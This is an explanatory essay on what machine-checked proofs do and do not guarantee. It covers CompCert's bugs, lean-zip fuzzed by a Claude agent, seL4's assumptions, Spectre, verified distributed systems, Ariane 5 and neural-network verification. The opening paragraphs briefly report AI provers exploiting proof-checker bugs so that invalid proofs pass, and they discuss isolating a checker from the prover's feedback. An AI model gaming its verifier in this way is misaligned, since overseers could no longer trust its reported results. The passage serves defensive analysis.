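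There are good reasons not to panic. The Collatz exploit needed a metaprogram, and a team can refuse proofs that include their own. The AI models that exploit bugs also find them for the developers, who fixed most of this summer's within hours or days. After a kernel bug is fixed, people can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel instead of redoing them, and only those that relied on the bug will fail. Brossard recommends rechecking every security-critical proof made with an affected version.

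On balance, these bugs matter much more than they did when people wrote all the proofs. The most useful precaution may be to keep one good checker out of the search and run it only on the final result. The prover then can't use feedback from that checker to adapt its proofs, though it could still exploit a bug it had read about. Kumar's proof shows why the checker also has to be up to date.

### What CompCert's theorem covers

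The compiler is the next program on the way to the binary. Csmith, which Yang and colleagues described in 2011, generates random C programs whose results the C standard fully determines. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two most widely used open-source compilers. Some bugs made the compiler crash, while others made it silently produce a program that gives wrong results.

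A bug of the silent kind can undo a proof about the source text. CompCert, the C compiler with a proof in Rocq, addresses this with a theorem that says roughly:

*If CompCert produces assembly code for a C program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, then the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the program.*

Observable behaviour includes calls to outside functions, such as those that print text, and their order. Undefined behaviour covers actions for which the C standard sets no requirements, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem doesn't apply to programs that do this, and it also allows the compiler to stop with an error message. If someone has also proved that a C program never does anything undefined and always meets its specification, the two proofs together imply that the assembly code meets the specification too.

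But a proof about a C program and a proof about its compiler can be combined only if both give C the same meaning. Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, gave this as a reason for not using CompCert. The seL4 proofs are in Isabelle and use their own formal account of C, and his team couldn't be certain that it agrees with CompCert's. He prefers translation validation, which means compiling with ordinary GCC and then using a tool to prove that the output of that compilation matches the source. This requires a new check after every compilation, but it removes the need to trust the compiler.

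Csmith's results for CompCert were very different from those for GCC and LLVM. Yang and colleagues found bugs in early versions of CompCert, all outside the proved parts. They then spent about six years of processor time testing a newer version and found no case where it generated wrong code.

### Where CompCert's bugs were

Eleven years later, Monniaux and Boulmé went through the bugs that people had found in CompCert and two of its offshoots. They sorted them by the stage of compilation:

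| Stage | Proved or trusted? | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the C text and working out its types | Partly proved | Two, both in rare cases |
| Translating and optimising | Proved | None |
| Describing what each assembly instruction does | Trusted | Several errors, most of them harmless so far |
| Expanding and printing the instructions | Trusted | Most of the total |
| Extraction to OCaml, and links to handwritten OCaml | Trusted | None |
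| Assembling and linking with another compiler's tools | Trusted | Not part of the count |

One of the two bugs in how CompCert read C appeared in a program with two arrays of the same name, a global one of three bytes and a local one of four. CompCert computed the size of the local array as 3 instead of 4.

The bugs in printing were even simpler. CompCert's proved part ends with a data structure that lists the instructions, and unproved code prints each instruction as text. For some instructions that multiply and add in one step, it printed the operands in the wrong order. In an offshoot for processors made by Kalray, it printed "and" instead of its opposite, "nand". The assembler accepts such text. The mistakes lasted so long because these instructions are rare. Randomly generated programs exposed the Kalray one. On four types of processor, a routine for copying memory also produced wrong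 code because it didn't correctly check whether two of its registers were the same.

The errors in describing instructions are more troubling. An instruction may overwrite some registers as scratch space, and CompCert's description has to list them. Several of the lists were incomplete. This did no harm because CompCert happened never to keep anything important in the unlisted registers. But a developer could have added a common optimisation that does so, proved it correct against the faulty list, and got a compiler that produces wrong code.

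Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that researchers have focused on the wrong parts of the trusted computing base. Much effort has gone into removing axioms and the unproved extractor, but no bugs had turned up in either. The bugs were in tedious printing code, and systematic tests of every instruction would have caught many of them.

They also report that CompCert has had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. That comparison is somewhat biased in CompCert's favour, because GCC and LLVM are far larger and have many more users to find faults. Comparing CompCert's own parts gives better evidence, because the same developers wrote them and the same users ran them. Nearly all the known bugs were in the small trusted part, and none were in the large proved part.

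### lean-zip

A proved program that came out in the spring of 2026 got a similar test within weeks. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and had proved it correct without human help. One of its main theorems is about a round trip:

*For any data shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes and any compression level, compressing the data and then decompressing the result succeeds and returns the original data.*

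De Moura presented lean-zip as verified end to end. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Gopinathan tested that claim in April, three months before he reported the Lean kernel bug.

The round-trip theorem is strong in one way and weak in another. It covers more inputs than any tests could. But a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged also satisfies it, and it concerns only files that lean-zip's own compressor made. An attacker would send a file that no compressor ever produced. (Lean-zip has other proofs, about its compression format and its checksum.)

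Gopinathan gave a Claude agent the code and tools for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. He first removed all the theorems and documentation, so that evidence that the code was proved wouldn't lead the agent to stop early. He also removed the optional links to the original C library, so that any compression fault would be in lean-zip itself.

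The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against six parts of the program, from decompressing raw data to extracting ZIP and tar archives. It also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses of zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, the tools found no memory faults, such as reads past the end of an array or uses of memory already freed, in the code that the agents had written in Lean. But four inputs crashed the program and revealed two bugs.

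The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime. When a program requests an array for n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, because every array starts with 24 bytes of administrative data. The addition uses 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to 0 at 2^64. For n = 2^64 − 1, the largest such number, the sum is 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, and the function that reads files tries to copy up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them, overwriting the memory that follows.

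This is the same mistake as in the midpoint function. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger it by declaring a compressed size of 2^64 − 1. The function that reserves memory for arrays is written in C++, which Lean proofs cannot cover, and every version of Lean 4 up to then had the fault. Once a program has overwritten its own memory, we can't use theorems about its Lean code to predict what it will do next. A fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan published.

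The other bug allowed a denial of service. Lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files, passed the declared size to the runtime without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file can declare a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). That number is too small to wrap around, so the runtime tries to allocate that much memory, fails, and stops the program. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first. Nobody had proved anything about the archive parser, so "end to end" was an overstatement.

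One missing check therefore exposed lean-zip to both bugs. If the parser had rejected sizes larger than the file, neither malicious archive would have worked. The runtime bug would still have affected other Lean programs that let an outsider choose how many bytes they read.

Gopinathan credits verification for the Lean code's clean record and compares the result with Csmith's findings for CompCert. The experiment only partly supports this, because Lean requires a proof or a run-time check before a program reads an array item. A Lean program without correctness theorems might therefore have passed the same memory tests. To separate the effect of the proofs from that of the language, someone would have to fuzz an unproved Lean version of zlib in the same way and compare wrong answers as well as memory faults. However, both bugs were in parts the proofs did not cover, which fits the pattern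 in CompCert.

### How small the trusted part can become

Proving the checker itself correct is one way to reduce what must be taken on trust. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents lean4lean, the checker written in Lean, with correctness proofs for parts of it. Work on these proofs uncovered a soundness bug, which the developers fixed. But the proofs don't protect the unproved parts, as the copied mistake of July showed. Sozeau and colleagues have also proved the correctness of a checker for a large part of Rocq.

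Proofs can also cover more of the steps from source code to binary. The new extractor from Rocq to OCaml is mostly proved correct. CakeML, a proved compiler for a relative of OCaml, produces machine code directly, so it needs no separate assembler. CompCertELF adds a proved assembler to CompCert for one family of processors, and the company AbsInt sells a tool that compares CompCert's output with the finished binary. Monniaux and Boulmé also propose moving the difficult choices between instruction sequences from CompCert's unproved printer into its proved part.

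Another method, already common in CompCert, is to check a program's answers instead of proving the program correct. For example, untrusted handwritten OCaml code chooses which values to keep in which registers, and CompCert checks the result. A bad choice can then make the compiler fail or the compiled program run slowly, but it doesn't have to make the compiled program wrong.

Nobody has joined all these pieces for a system like Lean. Voss (2025) wrote on a Lean forum that a verified path down to the hardware was very far off. He thought the most practical start would be to verify Lean's kernel in a language made for such proofs, like CakeML. That would still leave Lean's compiler unverified, along with the C++ code that failed in lean-zip. For now, he recommends several small, independent kernels.

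Even then, users would have to trust that the logic is consistent, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Researchers have shown that Rocq's core logic is consistent if standard set theory with some additional axioms is. Users then have to trust set theory instead, which mathematicians have used for a century without finding a contradiction.

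Some program also has to run before anything has checked it. A broken checker might accept a false proof of its own correctness, so the proofs about lean4lean, which Lean checks, can't rule out every fault in Lean. Ken Thompson made a similar point about compilers in a 1984 lecture. He described a C compiler that inserts a back door into the login program and inserts the code that does this into any new copy of the compiler, so nobody can find it by reading the source code. Checking the same proof with several programs, written by different people in different languages, makes accepting a false proof much less likely but can't rule it out.

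Finally, every compiler proof relies on a description of what the processor's instructions do. CompCert's incomplete lists of registers were errors in such a description, and no proof could have revealed them, because the proofs assumed the lists were correct. Monniaux and Boulmé think comparing this description with real machines should be the first priority for making CompCert more trustworthy. For one type of ARM processor, researchers have written a formal description and tested it with the manufacturer's test suite.

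## Do the assumptions about hardware and surroundings hold?

Even a correct binary runs on a physical processor, shares memory with other devices, and usually exchanges data with networks, disks or other companies' computers. A proof depends on assumptions about each of these. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, have published their assumptions and a record of where defects turned up.

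### What the seL4 proofs establish

An operating-system kernel has full access to the hardware, so a fault in it can affect every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed to be the first proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

The proof connects three descriptions of seL4 in the proof assistant Isabelle. The abstract specification gives the effect of each request a program can make. The executable specification, which a tool generates from a prototype in the functional language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code itself. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the executable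 one can do. Any Hoare triple proved about the abstract specification therefore also holds for the C code.

Ringer and colleagues estimate the effort at around 20 person-years and count 480,000 lines of specification and proof by 2014, or about 55 for each line of the original C code. Around 80 percent of the properties in the 2009 proof concerned invariants. These take a lot of work to prove because every function in the operating-system kernel must preserve them. For example, a property of the list of waiting programs has to be proved even for functions that never use the list. Klein and colleagues kept the design simple for this reason. Device drivers run outside seL4 as ordinary programs, interrupts are off most of the time, and the 2009 proof covers only machines with a single processor.

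Later security proofs showed that one program cannot change another's data without permission (integrity), block its access to resources (availability) or learn its secrets (confidentiality). These theorems hold only if the system is configured correctly. For example, if somebody gives two programs write access to each other's memory, seL4 will not stop them from changing each other's data.

seL4's developers report no functional defect in the verified code since 2009, in more than 15 years of tests and use. Over the same period, they found defects in unverified configurations, such as the one for several processor cores, and small defects in every class of unverified code that the verified configurations depend on. This is the developers' own count, but the comparison is a fair one, since the verified and unverified parts come from the same project and have gone through the same kinds of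 tests.

### What seL4 takes on trust

The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler was correct. Translation validation has since made that assumption unnecessary on some processor architectures. The proofs also cover more machines now. An older edition of seL4's list of caveats names one Arm platform with the full set of proofs. Today there are proofs for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, although not every property has been proved for each.

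seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains:

| Assumption | Current state |
|---|---|
| The handwritten assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm, which people review by hand |
| The boot code leaves memory in a proper starting state | About 1,200 lines; the team once proved an earlier version correct |
| The processor behaves as its formal model predicts | Nobody may tamper with it or run it outside its operating conditions |
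| Managing the caches has no effect on what seL4 computes | The proofs state this formally but don't prove it |
| No device writes to memory behind the processor's back | Drivers for such devices need proofs of their own |

The last row is about direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. seL4 keeps programs apart with a processor unit that checks every address a program uses, but this unit doesn't check the network card's writes. A faulty driver can give the card a wrong address and make it overwrite seL4, even though no program has broken any rule that the proof relies on.

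For the C code, the proof assistant checks that the list of assumptions is complete. *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on seL4's forum, explains that the prover starts from every entry point and requires either a proof or an explicit assumption for each function that the code calls. If a function has neither, the whole proof fails. There is no such check for hardware. The developers admit that the machine-checked proof doesn't force them to list every condition under which memory behaves normally while seL4 runs, so users have to trust them to have found them all.

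Such assumptions sometimes fail. Researchers proved the security of a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine, using a hardware model that left out caches. On a real processor, two addresses can refer to the same memory, with one access going through the cache and the other bypassing it. The cache and the memory may then hold different values, so the hypervisor can approve one value while the hardware uses the other. The same group showed that the security result doesn't hold on such machines.

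### How a secret leaks while the theorem stays true

Sometimes every instruction has exactly the effect that the model predicts, and an attacker still learns a secret. The Spectre attacks, which became public in January 2018, work this way. Here is the kind of code they exploit:

```
if i < length then
    y := table[64 * data[i]]
```

A tool can easily prove that this code never reads past the end of data, because the read happens only if i is in range. But the comparison may be slow, so instead of waiting, a fast processor predicts the outcome from earlier runs, continues on that basis, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong.

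Suppose an attacker runs the code many times with valid values of i, so that the processor predicts that the next value will be valid too. The attacker then supplies an i that lies past the end of data, where another program keeps a secret byte with the value 83. Before the comparison finishes, the processor reads 83 and loads entry 64 × 83 = 5,312 of table into its cache. When the comparison finishes, the processor discards y, but the entry stays in the cache, which makes it quicker to read. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 entries that the byte could have selected and finds that entry 5,312 is the fast one, so the secret must be 83.

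The theorem covers the contents of registers and memory, which end up exactly as if the forbidden read had never happened. It does not cover how long a read takes.

seL4's confidentiality proof has the same limit. It assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow, and the developers write that they know this to be false. The proof covers storage inside seL4 but not timing. Functional correctness and integrity don't depend on this assumption, because an attacker who measures time can read a secret but doesn't change anything.

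Engineers can reduce such leaks by clearing the caches when the processor switches between programs, or by giving each program its own part of a cache (cache colouring). David Cock and colleagues measured how much information timing channels can carry on seL4 and examined such countermeasures. Proving that these measures work would require a processor model that includes caches and timing, and manufacturers rarely publish enough detail to write one.

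### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Programs that run on several machines also depend on a network. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet, written mainly in Dafny, and Verdi, written in Rocq, keep copies of data on several servers so that the service keeps running if one crashes. Chapar, also written in Rocq, is a data store designed so that nobody sees an effect before its cause.

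They read the code, wrote down what it seemed to assume, and tried to break each assumption. Their test tool duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and made requests to the operating system fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 in all:

| Location | Bugs | Assumption that failed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication code | 5 | Messages arrive whole and exactly once, with no special characters | Chapar applied a duplicated packet again, which could replace a newer value with an old one |
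| Disk code | 3 | A crash or error never leaves disk operations half done or misread | Verdi erased its old snapshot before it had saved the new one |
| Resource limits | 3 | Packets and stack memory can be as large as necessary | Verdi's leading server crashed when another had fallen far behind |
| Specifications | 2 | The specification includes what users expect | A Chapar test program asserted a condition that it had just checked |
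| Verification tools | 3 | The tools run undisturbed and with the right libraries | An interruption could make IronFleet's verifier accept an incorrect program |

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement. Fonseca and colleagues had looked specifically for protocol bugs, which they report are numerous even in mature unverified systems. Nearly all the bugs were at the interfaces between proved code and something else. The code at these interfaces amounts to a few hundred lines, so testing it takes little effort, and the toolkit they built for this detects 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its communication or disk code.

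One crash did occur in proved code. Verdi has a recursive function that collects the log entries a lagging server has missed. Its proof in Rocq doesn't cover memory use. The OCaml version extracted from it uses stack memory for every entry, and when a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the stack overflowed. One lagging server could crash the others one after another this way. Proof at SPARK's Silver level doesn't rule out stack overflow either.

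The count of 16 includes one bug that IronFleet's developers dispute. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer detected repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. If a client resends "add 1" because the reply got lost, such a server may add 2. The developers answered that their specification did not require the server to prevent this, and they added a comment saying so. They were right about the wording, but their answer doesn't help a customer who relied on the word "verified".

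Three prototypes are a small sample. Fonseca and colleagues also looked mainly at the systems' own code, so they may have missed bugs in compilers or operating systems. Still, the pattern they found matches seL4's record and supports Smith's expectation that faults will lie in what the proof assumed about the software's surroundings.

### Checking a payment system against a copy of the world

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) examines whether the till at Dubray's restaurant in Kirkland, Washington, could lose track of a customer's money. A developer can at least read the documentation of an operating system, but the restaurant's payment system depends on an outside company, Finix, whose documentation doesn't answer every question.

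The till cannot communicate directly with the card terminal, so it requests the state of each payment from Finix every two seconds. Dubray had a model of the till, the terminal and Finix written in the specification language TLA+. A program called TLC then checked every state the model could reach, at most about a hundred, which is a proof by exhaustion. The main paths were correct, but there were seven gaps in how the code handled failures. Nearly all arose because the code gave up on a payment that might still go through and left no record of it for the routine that recovers lost payments.

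One gap arises when Finix's reply to a payment request gets lost. The till resends the request with the same identification key, and Finix rejects it as a duplicate. The till then reads the original payment's number from the rejection and checks that payment's status. If the check also fails, the till reports that the card was declined and leaves no note, even though the customer may have paid.

Dubray's other tests all ran against an emulator, a program that imitates Finix. When he sent a duplicate request to Finix's own test system, the rejection had a different format. The payment number wasn't in the field where his code looked for it, so the code handled the rejection as an ordinary error, which does leave a note. The gap in the model therefore could not lead to a lost payment with the real service, at least in the version he used. If somebody had corrected only the misreading of Finix's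 format, the loss would have become possible.

No amount of work with the emulator could have revealed this, because the emulator contained the same misreading as the code. Dubray calls this a "correlated oracle".

The most serious gap has not been confirmed. If an employee cancels a payment while the request to create it is still on its way, there may be nothing to cancel yet. The payment then appears, and the customer can still tap a card and pay for an order that the till shows as cancelled. This happens only if a cancellation doesn't block a creation request that reaches Finix later, and Finix's documentation doesn't cover this. Dubray reproduced the fault with the emulator but had no card terminal connected to the test system. He assumed the fault was real and wrote a fix, which seems sensible because the fix took little work.

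He was auditing his own system, and Claude models had written both the code and the checks. This is a reason for caution, although the results are unfavorable to him. His study also shows that the surroundings include people. An early version of the fix made refunds automatically, which would have let any employee issue one. No formal model contained a rule against this, and the fix changed only after the owner pointed out the problem.

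### Ariane 5: a proof with the wrong rocket in it

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to software in the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. Engineers had reused this software almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Part of the software aligned the unit before launch. That part served no purpose after lift-off, but an old Ariane 4 requirement kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight. It calculated the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point value to a 16-bit signed integer. On Ariane 5 the value exceeded 32,767, the largest such integer, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit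 had just failed in the same way because it ran the same program. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit.

In SPARK, somebody who wanted to prove the absence of run-time errors would need a contract like this:

```ada
function To_16_Bit (Bias : Long_Float) return Integer_16
  with Pre => Bias in -32_768.0 .. 32_767.0;
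```

The caller must then prove that the bias lies in this range. The bias comes from a sensor, so the proof needs an assumption about how fast the rocket can move sideways. Let's say that the bias never exceeds 10,000 on an Ariane 4 flight (an invented figure). The verification condition is:

0 ≤ Bias ≤ 10,000 implies −32,768 ≤ Bias ≤ 32,767

This is true by a factor of more than three. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the bias grows in proportion, it reaches 50,000, the assumption is false, and the proof doesn't apply to the flight. Every check would have passed, and the rocket would still have been lost. If the assumption had used Ariane 5's figures, the condition would have been "0 ≤ Bias ≤ 50,000 implies…", and a solver would have found a counterexample immediately.

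Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, think a contract would probably have saved Ariane 5. They note that the engineers' analysis of the range of values was right for Ariane 4, but the limit was recorded only in an obscure part of a mission document. If the limit had been a precondition in the code, they argue, any competent team would have checked every call against it.

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts this. He notes that the precondition Jézéquel and Meyer give has an upper limit but no lower one, so −40,000 would pass. This objection doesn't apply to a tool like GNATprove, which derives both limits from the rules of Ada. His much stronger objection is that the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so reviewers at the supplier had no figures to compare with the limit.

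The engineers had done much of what a proof would have demanded. They examined every operation that could fail and found seven variables at risk. To save processor time, they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because they judged them to be physically limited or to have a large safety margin. Today they might write that judgement as a "pragma Assume", which would put the assumption in the code, where Lions found no justification. I think this would have made the error more likely to be caught, but somebody would still have had to ask whether the assumption was true of the new rocket.

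A test could have answered the question without any proof. Lions concludes that feeding the unit simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault. But in the simulations of the whole flight, the engineers had replaced the real units with software that imitated them, as Dubray did with Finix.

Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disagrees with the inquiry's view that software errors caused the failure. He blames the engineers of the overall system, who never properly listed the quantities that the software shared with its environment. His account fits the counterfactual well, because the missing fact was about the rocket's flight path, and no programmer could have derived it from the code.

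### Reliable parts, unsafe system

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety, which people often confuse. A component is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it doesn't cause accidents. A lift that often refuses to move is unreliable but fairly safe. Accidents can also happen when every component meets its specification, because of the way the components work together.

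Her standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost on 3 December 1999. Its software was designed to turn off the engines once sensors in the legs detected the ground. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the jolt could make the sensors give a brief signal, which was normal for such sensors. The software treated the signal as a landing and probably shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The lander sent no data on its way down, so investigators could only name this as the most likely cause. Because the requirements implied this behaviour, a proof that the software met them would have succeeded.

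Ariane 5 is a similar case. The Lions report notes that the supplier of the inertial reference unit was only following its specification when it made the processor stop after an error. That rule made sense for random hardware faults, where a healthy backup can take over, but not for a design error that both units shared.

### Where a proof fits in a safety case

Regulators in several industries therefore ask for a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The argument starts from a hazard analysis, in which people list the ways the system could do harm and work back to what could cause each one. A proof supports some steps in the argument, and other evidence has to support the rest.

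For Ariane 5, part of such an argument might have looked like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The conversion succeeds if the bias stays between −32,768 and 32,767 | Proof |
| The bias stays in this range on every planned Ariane 5 flight | Trajectory data, and tests of the real unit with simulated flights |
| An error in both units at once doesn't leave the rocket without guidance | Hazard analysis, and a design that keeps sending the best available data |
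| The range is still right after several flights | Monitoring of the bias during each flight |

The second claim would have failed as soon as anyone looked for the evidence. Several of Lions's recommendations would in effect supply these rows, such as putting trajectory data into specifications and finding every implicit assumption the code makes about values from other equipment.

A safety case is vulnerable to bias because the people who write it usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review later found that those involved had already assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. A proof is less exposed to this bias because a checker's result doesn't depend on what the author hoped to show, but the checker examines only the first row of a table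 like the one above.

### What operating record would count?

seL4's record counts defects, and a lower number of defects doesn't automatically mean fewer accidents. To show that, somebody would have to compare accident rates, and accidents in critical systems are rare. Civil aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from any one cause. To support such a figure with 95 percent confidence from experience alone, a system would need about three billion hours without a single failure. Ten thousand machines running day and night would take 34 years.

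Comparing two groups takes less operating time. Suppose unproved systems have one accident per million hours and proved systems have half as many. Each group would need to run for roughly 50 million hours to give a good chance of telling the two rates apart. In that time, the unproved systems would have about 50 accidents and the proved systems about 25. Near misses are more common than accidents, so counting them too would shorten the wait.

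The groups being compared would also have to be alike. Teams that have the resources for a proof tend to test more and build simpler systems, and either habit could explain a better record. seL4 is unusually well suited to this comparison because it exists in verified and unverified configurations. If enough vehicles or medical devices ran each configuration for similar work, their operators could compare the failure rates directly.

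Investigators would also need to record the cause of each accident, including which assumption failed. If proved code disappears from the list of causes while the accident rate stays the same, the proofs are sound but most of the danger lies elsewhere, and the money would do more good spent on sensors, requirements or crew training.

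## Can a neural network be given such a proof?

A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights or parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function, and repeats this in each layer. Training sets the weights automatically from examples, and nearly everything the network does depends on them, so it has no line of code like the conversion that failed on Ariane 5.

People can try to prove that the code for training or running a network does its arithmetic as specified, which is an ordinary program proof. They can also try to prove that the network behaves in a certain way with its particular weights. A proof about the code holds whatever the weights are, so it can't show that a network recognises stop signs.

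### Certigrad: a proof about training

In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) proved the correctness of the training code in Certigrad, their system written in Lean. Training relies on the gradient, which measures how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Finding the exact gradient often takes too much computation, so Certigrad estimates it from random samples. They proved that these estimates are unbiased, meaning their average over all the random choices equals the true gradient.

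Suppose two training examples give gradients of 2 and 4, so the average is 3. A system that picks one example at random gets 2 or 4, which is right on average. If a bug made it always pick the first example, it would get 2 every time, and the proof would fail. Tests often miss such bugs because noisy data or a badly chosen model can cause the same poor results. Selsam and colleagues used Certigrad to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, and found the performance comparable to that of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

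But if somebody swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" in the training data, the estimates are still unbiased, and the network learns to label cats as dogs.

A newer project, *TorchLean* (2026), lets people write, run and verify networks in Lean. When an outside tool reports a proof about a network's behaviour, TorchLean checks the result against its own definition of the network.

### Local robustness

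Once training is over, a network is a fixed mathematical function, and people can prove things about it as they can about any other function. The difficulty is to say what it should do. Nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a cat", so nobody can write it as a postcondition. Researchers instead start from a picture x that a person has already labelled and require the network to give the same answer for all pictures close to it. This property is local robustness:

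*For every x′ in which no value differs from the one in x by more than ε, the network gives x′ the same class as x.*

People want this property because they can often find changes that are too small to see but make a network give a different answer.

Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If ε is 1/255, each number can stay the same or go up or down by one step on its scale. That allows up to 3^3072 variants of each picture, a number with 1,466 digits, so testing them all is impossible.

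Like many specifications of ordinary software, this one leaves a lot out. It doesn't require the answers to be correct, so a network that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly robust. It also covers only pictures nearly identical to x. This excludes a photograph of the same cat from another angle, which differs from x by far more than one step in most of its values.

### How a tool calculates a range

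Here is a network small enough to verify by hand. ReLU(z), the most common of the simple functions between layers, is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has one input and two units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose we want to prove that f(x) is at most 1.2 for every x from 0 to 2. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, passes a range through each operation:

- x lies in [0, 2], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2].
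- x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1].
- The difference is at least 0 − 1 and at most 2 − 0, so f(x) lies in [−1, 2].

This result is sound, because f(x) never leaves that range, but it is too loose to prove the property. For f(x) to be −1, the first unit would have to give 0 and the second 1, so x would have to be 0 and 2 at the same time. The range includes −1 because interval arithmetic treats the units as if their inputs were unrelated.

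A better method is to split the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, and to keep the expressions in x:

- For x in [0, 1], the second unit gives 0, so f(x) = x, which lies in [0, 1].
- For x in [1, 2], f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The true range is therefore [0, 1], and the property holds. Splitting without the expressions wouldn't have been enough, because on the second half intervals give [1, 2] minus [0, 1], which is [0, 2].

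Tools can sometimes avoid the split by bounding a unit's output between two straight lines, a method called linear bound propagation. For x in [0, 2], ReLU(x − 1) is never above x/2, and it is never below s(x − 1) for any slope s between 0 and 1. Since ReLU(x) is x here, f(x) is at least x − x/2, which is never negative, and at most x − s(x − 1). The largest value of this upper bound is 2 for s = 0, 1.5 for s = 1/2, and 1 for s = 1. A tool that searches for the best slope therefore gets the exact range without splitting. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, runs this search for many units at once on a graphics processor.

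*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents zonotopes as an efficient step beyond intervals. They enclose each unit between two parallel lines. For this network they give the bounds [0, 1.5], which are still too loose to prove the property. The tool in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) adds linear constraints to the zonotopes, which tightens the bounds and allows splitting.

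### Why the number of cases explodes

In a larger network, each layer's bounds build on those of the layer before, so they get looser with each layer, and no choice of slopes makes them exact. The tool then has to consider two cases, on and off, for each undecided unit, meaning one whose input can be either positive or negative. With n undecided units there are up to 2^n combinations, so 40 units can have more than a trillion.

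Many combinations never need checking. If x could range from −1 to 2, both units of f would be undecided, but the first can't be off while the second is on, since x would have to be both below 0 and above 1. Tools also use a method called branch and bound, which calculates bounds after each split and drops any branch where the bounds already prove the property.

No known method avoids the explosion for every network. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof translates a famous problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one unit can test this clause:

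ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

A ReLU unit can give 0 if a clause is true and 1 if all three of its parts are false. The sum of such units over all the clauses is 0 exactly when the whole formula is true. Adding two more units per variable, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), rules out inputs between 0 and 1, because for x in [0, 1] this difference is 0 only at the two ends. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the total can reach 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

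For a given choice of which units are on, the rest of the problem is linear and easy to check. This places the problem in NP and completes the proof. The result is less restrictive than Rice's theorem, because a tool can always settle a property of a ReLU network by checking every case, though this may take impractically long.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The 2017 paper also introduced Reluplex, a verifier that delays splitting. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and first solves only the linear constraints, so the solution may give a unit an output that doesn't follow from its input. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time and splits a unit only after repeated repairs.

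Katz and his colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and calculates a score for each of five pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property they checked is that the advice must not be "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

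This is a real safety requirement, and it covers a whole range of situations rather than only those close to one example. People could write it down because the inputs are physical quantities, so "straight ahead" can be defined as a range of angles. A requirement about recognising cats in images can't be written this way, because no range of pixel values means "cat".

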